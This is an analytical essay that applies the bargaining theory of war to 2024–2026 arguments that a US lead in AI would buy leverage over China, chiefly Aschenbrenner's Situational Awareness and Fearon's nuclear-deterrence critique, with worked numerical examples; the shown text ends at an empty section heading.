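# Leverage assumptions in 2024–2025 writings on a decisive US lead in AI

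## What leverage means in the bargaining theory of war

Several influential essays and policy papers published since 2024 claim that the further the United States gets ahead of China in AI, the better the terms it can get from Beijing. They usually measure the lead by how many months Chinese developers would need to match the best American system. The terms could concern anything the two governments bargain over, from rules for AI to trade and territory. Political scientists have long studied how a country's strength affects the terms it gets, mostly with a small mathematical model known as the bargaining theory of war. In that model, the claim holds over some ranges of strength but not others.

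In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the long essay *Situational Awareness*. Its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, will give "a decisive economic and military advantage". In October 2024 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed an "entente strategy" in *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which a coalition of democracies would gain a lead and bargain from it. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang reversed the idea with Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which the state that is behind has leverage because it can sabotage the leader's project. US government strategy and the talks with Beijing over chip exports draw on similar reasoning. The plainest statement is in Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper describing two possible futures, which calls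 a lead over the Chinese Communist Party "a fundamental prerequisite" for getting "favorable terms with authoritarian states". In the future Anthropic hopes for, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028, and Washington has "significant leverage" over Beijing on AI governance, strategic competition and trade.

### The bargaining range

War destroys things that both sides value. Whatever division a war would produce, the two sides could have agreed on it beforehand and kept what the fighting destroyed. The political scientist James Fearon built the standard model on that observation in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He illustrates it with two people who have $100 to divide. Each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance at the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that leaves each with more than $30.

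The general version needs only a few symbols. Call the state that is ahead in AI the leader, L, and the state behind it the follower, F. They are in dispute over a stake worth 1. L now holds a share q of it and F holds the rest. If they fight, L wins the whole stake with probability p and F wins it with probability 1 − p. The war costs L an amount c_L and costs F an amount c_F, whoever wins. On average, then, war is worth:

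- p − c_L to the leader
- 1 − p − c_F to the follower

If a settlement gives L a share x, L prefers it to war when x is more than p − c_L. F keeps 1 − x and prefers that to war when 1 − x is more than 1 − p − c_F, or equivalently, when x is less than p + c_F. Both sides therefore prefer any x between p − c_L and p + c_F to war, and these values form the bargaining range. Its width is c_L + c_F, so it exists whenever fighting costs anything, however lopsided the odds. A stronger leader has a higher p, which moves the whole range upward.

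The result assumes that there is one true value of p, that neither side is risk-seeking, and that the stake can be divided. Fearon defends the third assumption, which looks fragile, by pointing out that states can pay each other, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana and Alaska, or link one issue to another. Powell (2006) argues further that when a stake seems indivisible, the real obstacle is that the two sides cannot trust each other to keep a deal.

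Fearon measures the costs of war relative to the stake, so a war of fixed destructiveness has a small c_L when survival is in question and a very large one when the dispute is over trade rules. "Leverage over Beijing" may therefore mean quite different things for different items on Anthropic's list. The fallback in the model doesn't have to be war. Robert Powell (1996), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power*, allows for legal, military or political power, anything that lets one side impose an outcome at a cost. A cut-off of chips or an act of sabotage could replace war, with its own odds and costs.

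### When the leader's threat is credible

The bargaining range shows which deals are possible, but not whether L can get F to move away from q, the current division. In Powell's *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (1996), the two states can trade offers for as long as they like, keeping their present shares while they bargain, and either can go to war at any point. Powell also covers this kind of bargaining in a chapter of his 1999 book *In the Shadow of Power*.

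Imagine that L demands a larger share and F says no. L now has to choose between fighting, worth p − c_L, and carrying on as before, worth q. If q is the larger number, L will back down, and F, who can do the same sum, has no reason to concede anything. L's threat is credible only if

p − c_L > q.

Likewise, the follower's threat is credible only if p + c_F is less than q. When p meets neither condition, neither state can extract anything by threatening war. The range of p where this holds is as wide as the two sides' costs added together.

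If the stake is split evenly (q = 0.5) and a war would cost the leader a fifth of it (c_L = 0.2) and the follower a tenth (c_F = 0.1), the leader's threshold is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7.

| L's chance of winning, p | Value of war to L | Most F would concede to avoid war | L's share if F makes the final offer | L's share if L makes the final offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
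| 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.65 is a big military improvement, but it gains L nothing, because war would still leave L with 0.45 on average, less than the 0.5 it already has. At p = 0.8, L's threat of war becomes credible, and L gets between 0.6 and 0.9.

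Where the settlement falls in that interval depends on who makes the final offer. If F does, it offers 0.6, just enough to make fighting pointless for L. If L does, it can demand 0.9, because refusing would leave F with a war worth only 0.1. Making the final offer is therefore worth 0.3 to L, twice what L would gain if p rose by 0.15 and the same side still made the final offer. But it is hard for L to be sure of making the final offer, because F can answer a demand for 0.9 with a counteroffer slightly above 0.6, which L would rather take than fight. In Powell's game, where counteroffers are always possible and both sides know each other's costs, the stronger state ends up with p − c_L, the bottom of the range.

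Near p = 1, a further lead adds almost nothing. A leader with a 97% chance of victory can gain at most another 0.03 by improving its odds. If L makes the final offer, it gains nothing more once p reaches 0.9, because F would then give up the entire stake to avoid a war. The relation between lead and terms is therefore flat at first, then steep, then flat again.

This depends on L being the one who has to start the war. In Fearon's own bargaining game, the first state takes what it wants, and the second must either accept the new situation or fight to reverse it. The first state can then take everything up to p + c_F, and no threshold applies. With the same numbers, L could seize 0.6 at even odds and 0.75 at p = 0.65, so any increase in p lets it take more. The political scientist Todd Sechser, in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, gets the same result from an ultimatum that automatically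 leads to war if the target refuses. A modest lead may therefore help the leader if it wants something it can take or withhold by itself. But to get Beijing to sign, inspect or stop something, it needs a threat that it would actually carry out, so the threshold applies.

Preventing an attack is easier than extracting a concession. In the example, F can credibly threaten war only if p falls below 0.4, so L is safe from demands even at parity. Anthropic describes an overwhelming American advantage as "a powerful deterrent to aggression", a claim that requires a much smaller lead than its claim about favorable terms. Thomas Schelling, the economist whose work on coercion underlies much of this literature, distinguished deterrent threats from "compellent" ones, which are meant to make a rival do something.

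The example has so far held costs fixed while varying p, but the superiority that improves the odds of victory may also lower its cost, an effect that Sechser includes in his model. If better AI cuts c_L from 0.2 to 0.05, the threshold drops from 0.7 to 0.55, and a leader with p = 0.65 gains leverage. The phrase "decisive advantage" makes most sense if it means that the leader could defeat the follower at a cost it would accept. If c_L is above 0.5 in the example, no value of p makes the threat credible, even if victory is certain. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so c_L may well be that high for most disputes between them. If so, a lead in AI would have to lower the cost of war, not just improve the odds of winning, to create leverage.

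### From months of lead to a settlement

"A bigger lead means better terms" is really several claims, and the model makes it possible to pull them apart. For the conclusion to follow, all of these have to hold:

1. Months of lead become military capability. A better model in a data center has to turn into better weapons, cyber operations, intelligence or logistics before the follower catches up.
2. The capability changes p or the costs. A capability that neither improves L's odds, nor makes war cheaper for L, nor makes it more painful for F leaves the bargaining range where it was.
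3. The follower sees the change. F concedes on the basis of the p it believes in.
4. The threat is credible. L must prefer carrying it out to living with the present division.
5. The settlement lasts. Both sides must go on preferring the deal to war after they have signed it.

Anthropic's paper argues mainly for the first of these. It says that a regime with a new AI capability in autonomous targeting or finding software vulnerabilities could field it "in weeks, not years". That would make even a short lead militarily useful, but it doesn't show whether the resulting p is above or below the threshold.

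Fearon locates the two main causes of war in the third and fifth links. In his model, if both states know p and both sides' costs, and can trust each other to keep a bargain, the stronger state gets its concession without a fight.

### Private information

Governments know things about their own forces, and about how much they are willing to suffer, that their rivals do not, and they have good reasons to lie about them. A follower that would give in under pressure gains by announcing that it will fight, so the leader learns nothing from the announcement. Fearon's best example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly beat Japan and refused to compromise seriously over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence on Russian weaknesses and knew how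 much its own army had improved, but it could not use this in the negotiations. The Russians would not have believed a boast, and explaining the plan of attack would have spoiled it.

A state whose AI advantage consists of secret cyber capabilities would face the same problem. F would keep bargaining on the old estimate of p unless the state revealed the vulnerabilities it had found, which would let F repair them.

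Private information also means that greater strength can bring both better terms and a greater risk of war. Powell works out a case in which each side knows only that the other's cost of fighting lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If d is the gap between p and q, the probability of war is d − d² until d reaches one half, and 25% beyond that. With an even initial split, this gives about 13% at p = 0.65, 21% at p = 0.8 and 25% at p = 1. These percentages depend on the assumed spread of costs, but under quite general conditions war is least likely when the division of benefits matches the division of power. A leader that pulls far ahead while the old division of benefits stays in place moves away from that match.

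Uncertainty also makes the credibility threshold less sharp, and here that helps the leader. In Powell's case, at p = 0.65, a follower with ordinary costs still offers L nothing beyond its present half. But a follower with very high costs of war (c_F above 0.7) offers a little more, because it can't rule out that L's costs are low enough to make the threat credible. The flat stretch in the earlier example therefore wouldn't be completely flat if neither side knew the other's costs exactly.

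Sechser reaches a related result by looking at the leader's choice of demand. Suppose p = 0.8 and c_L = 0.2, and L does not know whether F is tough, with a war cost of 0.1, or weak, with a cost of 0.2. L can demand 0.9, which either type will accept, or the whole stake, which only the weak type will accept. L does better on average by demanding the whole stake if it puts the chance of facing a tough follower below 25%. If the lead grows until war costs L only 0.05, that threshold rises to 40%, because L loses less if F refuses and they fight. Sechser concludes that power emboldens a state as well as intimidating its rival, so stronger states may fail more often when they make threats. He cites his research with Matthew Fuhrmann, which found that states with an advantage in nuclear weapons tended to fail more often when they made threats. Stronger states can still do better on average, since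 the demands that succeed are larger.

### Commitment problems

Fearon's second reason is that, even without secrets, a deal both sides prefer to war can fail because one of them will later have a reason to break it and no higher authority can stop it. The best-known cause is an expected shift in power. If L is going to be much stronger next year, F has little reason to believe that L will be content with this year's terms, and may in some conditions prefer to attack now. Another cause is an advantage in striking first. With the costs used above, no peaceful division is safe once attacking first, instead of being attacked, adds more than 0.3 to a state's chance of winning. A third arises when the thing under negotiation is itself a source of power. In 1939 Stalin demanded islands and bases from Finland to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused because they feared he would use them to extract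 more. The Soviet Union won the war that followed and took more territory than it had first asked for, but Sechser puts the Soviet dead at perhaps 127,000. A state can therefore have a high p and make a real threat without getting a settlement. Advanced chips are more like those islands than like money, because the side that receives them could use them to extract more.

Even if the balance of power stays the same, a follower is less willing to concede when it may face further demands. Sechser adds a possible second dispute to his model and finds that a weak target will then refuse some demands it would have accepted if the first dispute were the last. It refuses in the hope of seeming tough and facing a smaller demand next time. A leader that wants a concession therefore has to convince the follower both that it will act if the follower refuses and that it will make no further demands if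 the follower agrees. A growing lead makes the threat more believable but probably makes the promise of restraint less so.

### What the model leaves out

Fearon treats each state as a single rational actor, which he acknowledges is a simplification. Leaders who order a war may enjoy its benefits while soldiers and citizens bear its costs, in which case the c_L that governs the decision is smaller than the country's true cost. Domestic politics can also narrow the range of available deals. Eighteenth-century princes traded provinces fairly freely, but nationalism later made such trades much harder.

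Misperception may be the more serious omission for a technology whose military value is so difficult to judge. Two governments with the same information can still reach different estimates of p because the problem is too complicated for them. If rational leaders learned about relative strength by bargaining, the diplomatic record should show them concluding from a rival's firmness that they were less likely to win than they had thought. Fearon wrote that he did not know of "a single clear instance" of this in any international crisis, although leaders often revise their views of a rival's resolve. This gives little reason to assume that either Beijing or Washington would judge an American lead correctly. Erik Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not enough to explain why a particular war broke out, a task he compares to explaining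 why a coin landed heads. The numbers above can therefore help show the direction of a change's effect, but they cannot forecast an actual crisis.

The model has only two states. Powell and Sechser both call this a limitation because coalitions can form against a state that grows too strong, and allies can join a war or stay out. The American position in AI depends unusually heavily on other countries. Anthropic credits the US lead in computing power partly to firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Each of those governments has its own estimate of p and its own costs of war, and Taiwan's costs could be far higher than those of the United States.

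## Situational Awareness, June 2024: a deal offered once victory is certain

Leopold Aschenbrenner wants the United States to get so far ahead of China in AI that nobody doubts who will win, and only then to offer Beijing a deal. Most of *The Free World Must Prevail*, the chapter of *Situational Awareness* that sets out this plan, explains why being ahead would matter so much. The deal takes up one short paragraph and depends on the prediction that Chinese leaders will "know they won't win".

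### How a lead in AI would become military dominance

The argument begins with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, including AI research. Whoever has it can run millions of copies to design a better generation of AI, which then designs an even better one. Aschenbrenner expects this "intelligence explosion" to lead from AGI to superintelligence within a year or two. In Dwarkesh Patel's *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a podcast interview released the same day as the essay, he pictured 100 million automated researchers doing a decade of AI research in a year.

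The leader would then use its superintelligence to develop robotics and weapons. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects a century of military progress in less than ten years. He compares this to an army that goes from horses and rifles to tanks in a couple of years, and to supersonic aircraft and nuclear missiles a couple of years after that. Robot factories would also let the leader outproduce its rival, with millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones.

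Aschenbrenner cites the 1991 Gulf War as evidence that a large technological lead wins wars. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. Attackers normally need three to five times as many troops as entrenched defenders, but the American-led coalition barely matched Iraq in numbers. Its technology, however, was 20 to 30 years ahead, with guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. By his figures, the ground war took 100 hours, and the coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. He argues that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be just as decisive.

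At a century of technological progress per decade, a two-year lead amounts to 20 years of technology and a three-year lead to 30, which is roughly the range of the Gulf War gap. A one-year lead amounts to only about ten years.

A lead of a few months would be enough only if the leader could win before building its robot armies. Aschenbrenner thinks this is plausible if the intelligence explosion is fast, because a few months could then separate roughly human-level AI from AI far beyond that level. The leader might shut down its rival's forces by hacking, threaten every opposing official with small drone swarms, or develop a bioweapon and keep the cure to itself. But he told Patel that he had "some uncertainty" about how easy a decisive advantage would be, and that he was fairly confident only about a leader with a two-year lead and the robots already built.

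He also claims that the advantage would hold against nuclear forces. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines and mobile missile launchers. Millions of mouse-sized drones could slip into the rival's territory and sabotage its weapons. Factories could turn out thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile, and superintelligence might invent something new, such as a way to switch off nuclear weapons from a distance. The leader could then destroy a rival's military power "without taking significant casualties". In the bargaining model, this means p, the leader's chance of winning, is close to 1 and c_L, the cost of the war to the leader, is close to 0, and the proposed deal requires both.

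### The deal, and two uses for the same lead

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner hopes for a lead of about two years. With only two months, the United States would rush through its own intelligence explosion with no margin for safety, for fear of a Chinese breakthrough. With two years, it could "cash in" part of the lead, for example by pausing for six months in the middle of the explosion to make sure it could control its new systems, or by moving a large share of its computing power from making AI more capable to making it safe. A six-month pause would still leave it 18 months ahead, but would put a country that started with a two-month lead four months behind.

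The leader can't use the same months of its lead for both safety and leverage. If a two-year lead in AI equals a 20-year lead in military technology, a six-month pause cuts the military lead to 15 years. A government that intends to pause and still make its victory obvious therefore needs a larger lead than one that intends to do only one of these.

*Situational Awareness* rejects a treaty between near-equals. It argues that nuclear arms control worked in the 1980s because each side kept thousands of warheads, so a secret crash programme would have changed little. If a three-month lead in AI is enough to win, either side could win by cheating for three months. A two-year lead makes cheating much less tempting for the follower, since a few months of it would not close the gap.

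Under the deal, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. Aschenbrenner told Patel that the deal would also cap China's computing power, with the cap set as a ratio and enforced with the help of AI systems on opposing sides.

That ratio would have to be very lopsided. Earlier in the interview, discussing the risk that Middle Eastern governments might seize American-built data centres, Aschenbrenner said that a three-to-one advantage in computing power was "not that great". The weaker side would still have the equivalent of 33 million brilliant scientists, perhaps enough to invent new weapons of mass destruction. By the same reasoning, China would have to settle for well under a quarter of the two countries' combined computing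 power, in the technology that he expects to decide national power. In the model, the leader would be demanding a share x far above the 0.5 it holds at the start. If the two sides can keep making counteroffers, the leader ends up with p − c_L. To get 0.8, it needs certain victory (a p of 1) if war would cost it 0.2, or a p of 0.85 if war would cost it 0.05.

### Showing the lead while hiding it

Suppose p is actually 0.95 and war would reduce the leader's payoff by 0.2. Fighting is then worth 0.75 to the leader, well above the 0.5 it already has, so its threat is credible. But if the follower believes p is 0.65, it calculates that fighting is worth only 0.45 to the leader and concludes that the threat is a bluff. The leader then has to prove its strength, back down, or fight a war that both sides could have avoided.

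Aschenbrenner wants to keep much of the proof secret. Another chapter, *Lock Down the Labs*, calls for data centres with no connection to outside networks and the physical security of a military base. Researchers would be constantly monitored, work in rooms built for handling classified material, and each know only part of the project. These measures are meant to prevent theft, since a finished AI model is just a large file. If China stole an automated AI researcher on the eve of the intelligence explosion, it could start its own and the American lead would vanish. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes five security levels, the highest of which must withstand spy agencies with more than 1,000 specialists. According to Sella Nevo, lead author of the RAND report on the subject, a government AI project would need that level against a rival like China.

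States have faced this difficulty with other secret weapons, which leave a rival "unaware of, and unimpressed by, the real balance of power", as the political scientists Brendan Green and Austin Long write in *Conceal or Reveal?*. They find that states are more willing to show a secret capability when they could potentially duplicate it and when they doubt that the rival could counter it. A leader that had found hundreds of flaws in Chinese software could demonstrate one and keep the rest secret. Revealing any of the recipe for its best model would be riskier if, as Aschenbrenner thinks, someone could pass on the essentials in an hour's conversation.

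Patel pointed out that satellites can see a leader's data centres and that outsiders can estimate how much electricity they draw. Aschenbrenner lists a 100-gigawatt computing cluster on American soil among the things that would make American victory clear to China. But he expects China to do best on electricity. In a decade China added about as much generating capacity as the entire United States has, and he thinks it could outbuild America on the largest clusters. He expects the American advantage to lie in algorithms, where it might be worth a cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, and he wants to hide the algorithms most of all. A Chinese analyst who counted power stations and data centres could therefore honestly conclude that China was winning.

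A country that knows it is behind may still not think it has lost. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller suggests that Beijing might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first and then copy them, confident that China would be better at applying the technology. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

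The claim that "they'll know they won't win" is therefore most plausible when the lead has lasted long enough to produce weapons the follower can see and cannot counter. Fleets of drones and working missile defences are such weapons, and a government can display them without explaining how it designed them. The follower cannot see an advantage that exists for a few months inside a sealed data centre. A fast intelligence explosion may make a short lead more useful in a war, but it leaves the leader very little time to convince anyone before the moment for a deal has passed.

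### Inspections after a victory

The deal would also need inspections, which can endanger the state being inspected. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) models a state that could secretly arm and a rival that wants to stop it. Inspections have to be thorough enough to catch cheating, or the rival won't accept the deal. But inspectors who look for banned weapons also learn where the state's other weapons are, how well they work and who guards them. If they learn too much, the rival does better by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the deal. A deal is possible only when some level of inspection is thorough enough for the rival and safe enough for the state. If inspectors learned nothing except whether the state was complying, there would always be such a level, however tempting it was to cheat.

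Their historical cases fit this quite well. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They reached no agreement on aircraft, because civilian factories could quickly switch to making bombers and only inspectors could have told the difference. Britain refused inspections partly because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material had fallen. In the 1980s, American and Soviet negotiators got around this problem for intermediate-range missiles by using a sensor at the gate of one factory. It could tell whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

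For arms control, AI looks more like aircraft than battleships. Coe and Vaynman expect the conflict between monitoring and secrecy to be worst when civilian and military versions of a technology look alike, when the monitored sites hold other secrets and when the state is generally closed. A limit on Chinese computing power would meet all these conditions. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because monitoring it would intrude so far into each side's military and economic secrets. If both countries locked down their laboratories as Aschenbrenner recommends, they would also shut out the kind of spies whose reports made the naval treaties possible.

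Situational Awareness uses Iraq's defeat as its example, but Iraq is an awkward case for its argument. After 1991 Iraq's government can have had little doubt about American military power. By 1996 it had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, although it hoped to resume them once sanctions ended. Both countries would have gained from a deal in which Iraq proved that it had disarmed and the United States left it alone. But the office that had hidden the weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and he lived in the palaces that inspectors wanted to search. Washington was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed inspectors mostly at those sites. American officials took this as a sign that Iraq was hiding something, and the United States invaded in 2003.

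Postwar investigators thought Saddam wanted Iran to believe he still had the weapons. Coe and Vaynman instead attribute his behaviour to fear for his own safety, citing captured recordings in which he and his officials discuss the danger from inspections. Either way, the winner of the period's most lopsided victory did not get a settlement it could verify. Aschenbrenner's deal would stand a better chance if it covered only limits that the United States could check from outside, such as the number and size of China's largest data centres. But it would then leave out most of what he wants to control, including the algorithms and what smaller clusters could do with them.

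### The cost of winning against a nuclear state

Suppose the follower does see the lead, and the leader has a 0.95 chance of winning a war. If the leader's losses from the war, c_L, would be 0.6, fighting is worth 0.95 − 0.6 = 0.35 to it. The leader already has 0.5, so its threat to fight is still not credible. At these odds, the threat becomes credible only if c_L falls below 0.45. The Gulf War is not evidence that c_L would fall that low, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

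Fearon himself took up this question in September 2025 in a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution* cites Aschenbrenner's essay among the works that expect AI to transform warfare as nuclear weapons did. Following Thomas Schelling, Fearon argues that nuclear weapons were revolutionary because a state could use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7% as many people as the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The United States, despite its enormous superiority, has gained no noticeable power to make the Kim government stop building them.

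A state with AGI could escape this situation by destroying the rival's whole arsenal in a first strike or by building a nearly perfect defence. Fearon thinks neither is likely, even with superintelligence.

A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores of weapons at almost the same moment. Thousands of sensors, missiles, machines and people would have to work as planned without ever having rehearsed under real conditions. Fearon doesn't see how AGI could reliably estimate the odds of success with no real cases to learn from. The follower could make the strike harder by using decoys or by randomizing its movements, which even a superior intelligence couldn't predict. Hacking the command system might delay retaliation, but the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered. States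 could also isolate their command systems more thoroughly from outside networks and use printed tables of random codes.

Even small failure rates matter. If the follower has 100 weapons and the attacker has a 99.9% chance of destroying each one, the chance that at least one survives is almost 10%, assuming failures are independent. Whether the leader would run that risk depends on what is at stake. Suppose that p is 0.95, that the leader loses 0.05 in the conventional part of the war, and that retaliation would be ten times as bad as losing everything in dispute. The threat is then credible only if the chance of retaliation is below 4%. If retaliation would be no worse than losing everything in dispute, the leader could tolerate a chance of up to 40%. A leader fighting for national survival might therefore accept the risk of a strike, while the threat of the same strike may not be credible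 enough to extract a treaty on AI safety.

Fearon thinks a perfect defence is even harder to achieve. Attackers can use hypersonic missiles, or weapons that travel partly in orbit, and vary their paths unpredictably. They can add decoys and program the missiles before launch so that there is no signal to intercept. Aschenbrenner cites the Iranian attack on Israel in 2024, when defenders reportedly stopped 99% of about 300 missiles. Against 300 nuclear missiles, the same success rate would let three through. Attackers could also deliver a bomb without a missile. Fearon notes that smugglers bring huge quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them, and that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields. A state that lost faith in its missiles could hide small nuclear devices inside its rival's territory or on the seabed. If AI made the oceans transparent, China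 could move missile submarines to Qinghai Lake, out of reach of enemy ships.

Fearon and Aschenbrenner disagree mainly about how quickly each side could act. Most of Fearon's countermeasures use existing technology, and a follower can prepare many of them years in advance, but it has to see the danger first. Aschenbrenner's leader completes decades of weapons development in a few years and could strike before the follower had adapted. His infiltrating drones would also overcome part of Fearon's objection, because a leader with a drone beside every launcher would observe its targets instead of predicting where they were. But it would have to get the drones there unnoticed, and it couldn't be sure it had found every weapon. New weapons also take time to build. Fearon points out that even a brilliant idea for a drone swarm requires factories, supply chains and thousands of decisions inside a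 military before anyone can use it.

He concedes that some imaginable AI capabilities would defeat his argument. He has no answer if AGI could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge of nuclear weapons, although he doubts that nuclear war would then be among the world's five biggest problems. But he objects to assuming such capabilities freely. If superintelligence can do anything that physics allows, he argues, racing to build it makes little sense, because no safeguard would be strong enough to trust even one's own government with it.

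Fearon relies partly on work by Edward Geist, who argues that combining the data needed for a disarming strike may be beyond any computer. Geist's argument is weaker support than it looks, since an attacker needs a good enough picture rather than a perfect one, but the rest of Fearon's case doesn't depend on it. Judging by these two texts, Fearon has the stronger argument, because Aschenbrenner's scenario fails if even a few of the follower's weapons get through. *Situational Awareness* lists ways in which a strike might succeed but doesn't estimate how reliable it would be. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that Aschenbrenner is too optimistic that AGI would not lead to nuclear war and too pessimistic about international cooperation.

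Fearon expects AGI to bring only "limited" leverage, at least against nuclear states, which can answer threats to their most important interests by raising the risk of nuclear war. He compares pre-nuclear conflicts between great powers to wrestling matches, which the stronger side wins, and nuclear ones to auctions, in which the side that cares more may outbid the stronger one. A lead in AI could still decide a fight over marginal territory, or over anything else the follower would not risk nuclear war to keep. This claim is weaker than Aschenbrenner's and fits his deal badly, because Beijing would probably see a permanent cap on China's computing power, under a "US-led" world order, as a threat to its vital interests.

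### Political will

Aschenbrenner calls his outlook "AGI realism", and some of its critics dispute the idea that technology decides wars. They argue that most wars are limited, meaning each side commits only part of its strength for a particular political goal, and that the outcome often depends on how long each is willing to keep fighting. The United States had an economy more than 1,000 times the size of Afghanistan's and better weapons of every kind, but it withdrew in 2021 and the Taliban returned to power.

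The model can account for part of this criticism, since a country that cares little about a dispute has a high c_L even if its losses are small. In Afghanistan, the United States could defeat almost any force that stood and fought, but its leaders eventually decided that the result wasn't worth the continuing expense. Better technology may change that calculation, because a government needs less public support to continue a war if machines do the fighting and few soldiers die. The critics accept that AI could make wars cheaper for the United States. Aschenbrenner's promise of victory without significant casualties therefore partly answers them, provided the enemy can't retaliate against American cities.

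Other difficulties would remain. Jon Lindsay, a political scientist at Georgia Tech, writes in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025) that "AI-enabled war is still a costly bargaining process". Machines can collect data and fire weapons, he argues, but people still have to decide what they are fighting for and when to stop. He also puts the chance of AGI by 2027, or even 2041, at about zero, an estimate that the pace of progress since then has made hard to defend. His point about war doesn't depend on that forecast, but it would be weaker if governments began handing such decisions to AI.

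Fearon adds two reasons to doubt that AGI would make conquest easy, even without nuclear weapons. Better surveillance and targeting probably help defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground. And when both sides can hack, neither can be sure that its own systems will work when needed, which should make complicated attacks less attractive. He concedes that a state could gain a lot in the short run if it could remove every intruder from its own networks while disabling its rival's.

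Afghanistan is an imperfect comparison, since the United States would not have to govern China to get an agreement on AI. Technology works much more reliably for some tasks than for others. Driving an army out of Kuwait was a military job with a clear end, and so, in principle, is destroying a data centre. Making a government obey limits on its research for decades takes continuous monitoring and a willingness to punish violations long after the crisis has passed. The leading country would have to keep its threat credible through changes of president and public mood, even for violations that might look too small to fight about.

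## Why a fast-growing lead can provoke an attack before it buys a settlement

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to offer China a deal once American victory is clear. Before then, China can see the lead growing and can still act to stop it. Situational Awareness discusses this period mostly in its last footnote, which predicts a "big incentive to try to disable the enemy superintelligence clusters" before the leading side can turn its AI into missile defences or drone swarms. The main text calls the incentives for first strikes "tremendous". One reason it gives for offering the deal is to avoid "last-ditch military attempts" at sabotage, but the offer would come after China's best chance to attack had passed.

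Political scientists call an attack preventive if it is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) generalizes an earlier model by Fearon to work out when such an attack makes sense, even for a state that knows exactly how strong both sides are.

### When waiting is worse than fighting

In the earlier examples, the two states divided the stake once. Suppose now that the stake yields 1 every period, like the income from a territory, and that the states can redivide it each period. Both discount the future by a factor d, so a benefit next period is worth d times the same benefit today. (In the example about private information, d stood for something else.) If d = 0.9, owning the whole stake forever is worth 1 today plus 9 for all later periods.

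F's chance of winning a war is f now and falls to f' next period, where it stays. Whoever wins takes the stake for good, and the damage from the war reduces F's payoff by c_F in every period. Attacking now is therefore worth (f − c_F)/(1 − d) to F.

If F waits, the most L can concede today is the whole of today's stake, worth 1. From the next period L is stronger and leaves F only what F could get by fighting then, which is f' − c_F per period. Waiting is worth at most 1 + d(f' − c_F)/(1 − d). Comparing the two values and rearranging, F attacks if

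f − d·f' > (1 − d)(1 + c_F).

With d = 0.9 and c_F = 0.1, the right side is 0.11.

- If F's chance falls from 0.4 to 0.35, the left side is 0.085 and there is peace. Attacking is worth 3 to F, and waiting can be worth up to 3.25.
- If it falls from 0.4 to 0.1, the left side is 0.31 and F attacks. Attacking is still worth 3, but waiting is worth only 1, because from the next period a war would gain F nothing and L has no need to offer it anything.
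- If it falls from 0.4 to 0.1 in six steps of 0.05, one per period, the left side never rises above 0.085 and the peace holds throughout.

The speed of F's decline matters more than its final size. F ends up equally weak whether its chance drops to 0.1 at once or over six periods, but the slow decline is safer because L can compensate F again after every step. Starting from a chance of 0.4, F will tolerate a loss of at most about 0.08 in one period.

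Even with the slow rise, the leader has to make large concessions at first. To keep F from attacking, L has to let it have 0.75 of the stake in the first period, 0.70 in the second, and so on down to 0.50 in the sixth. From the seventh period on, L can give F nothing without provoking an attack. If each state began with half the stake, L would spend the first five periods with less than it started with.

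This version of the condition assumes that L can always push F down to its war value, which is unfavorable to F. A leader whose chance of winning is below the credibility threshold (0.7 in the earlier example) can't do that, so if F's chance of winning has fallen only to 0.35, F would keep its half.

Powell shows that a first-strike advantage works through the same mechanism. If a state keeps bargaining instead of attacking, its rival gets the chance to strike first, which amounts to a sudden shift of power in the rival's favour. Aschenbrenner's footnote combines the two problems, because everyone in the race he describes fears both falling behind and being hit first.

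### Better terms later, more danger now

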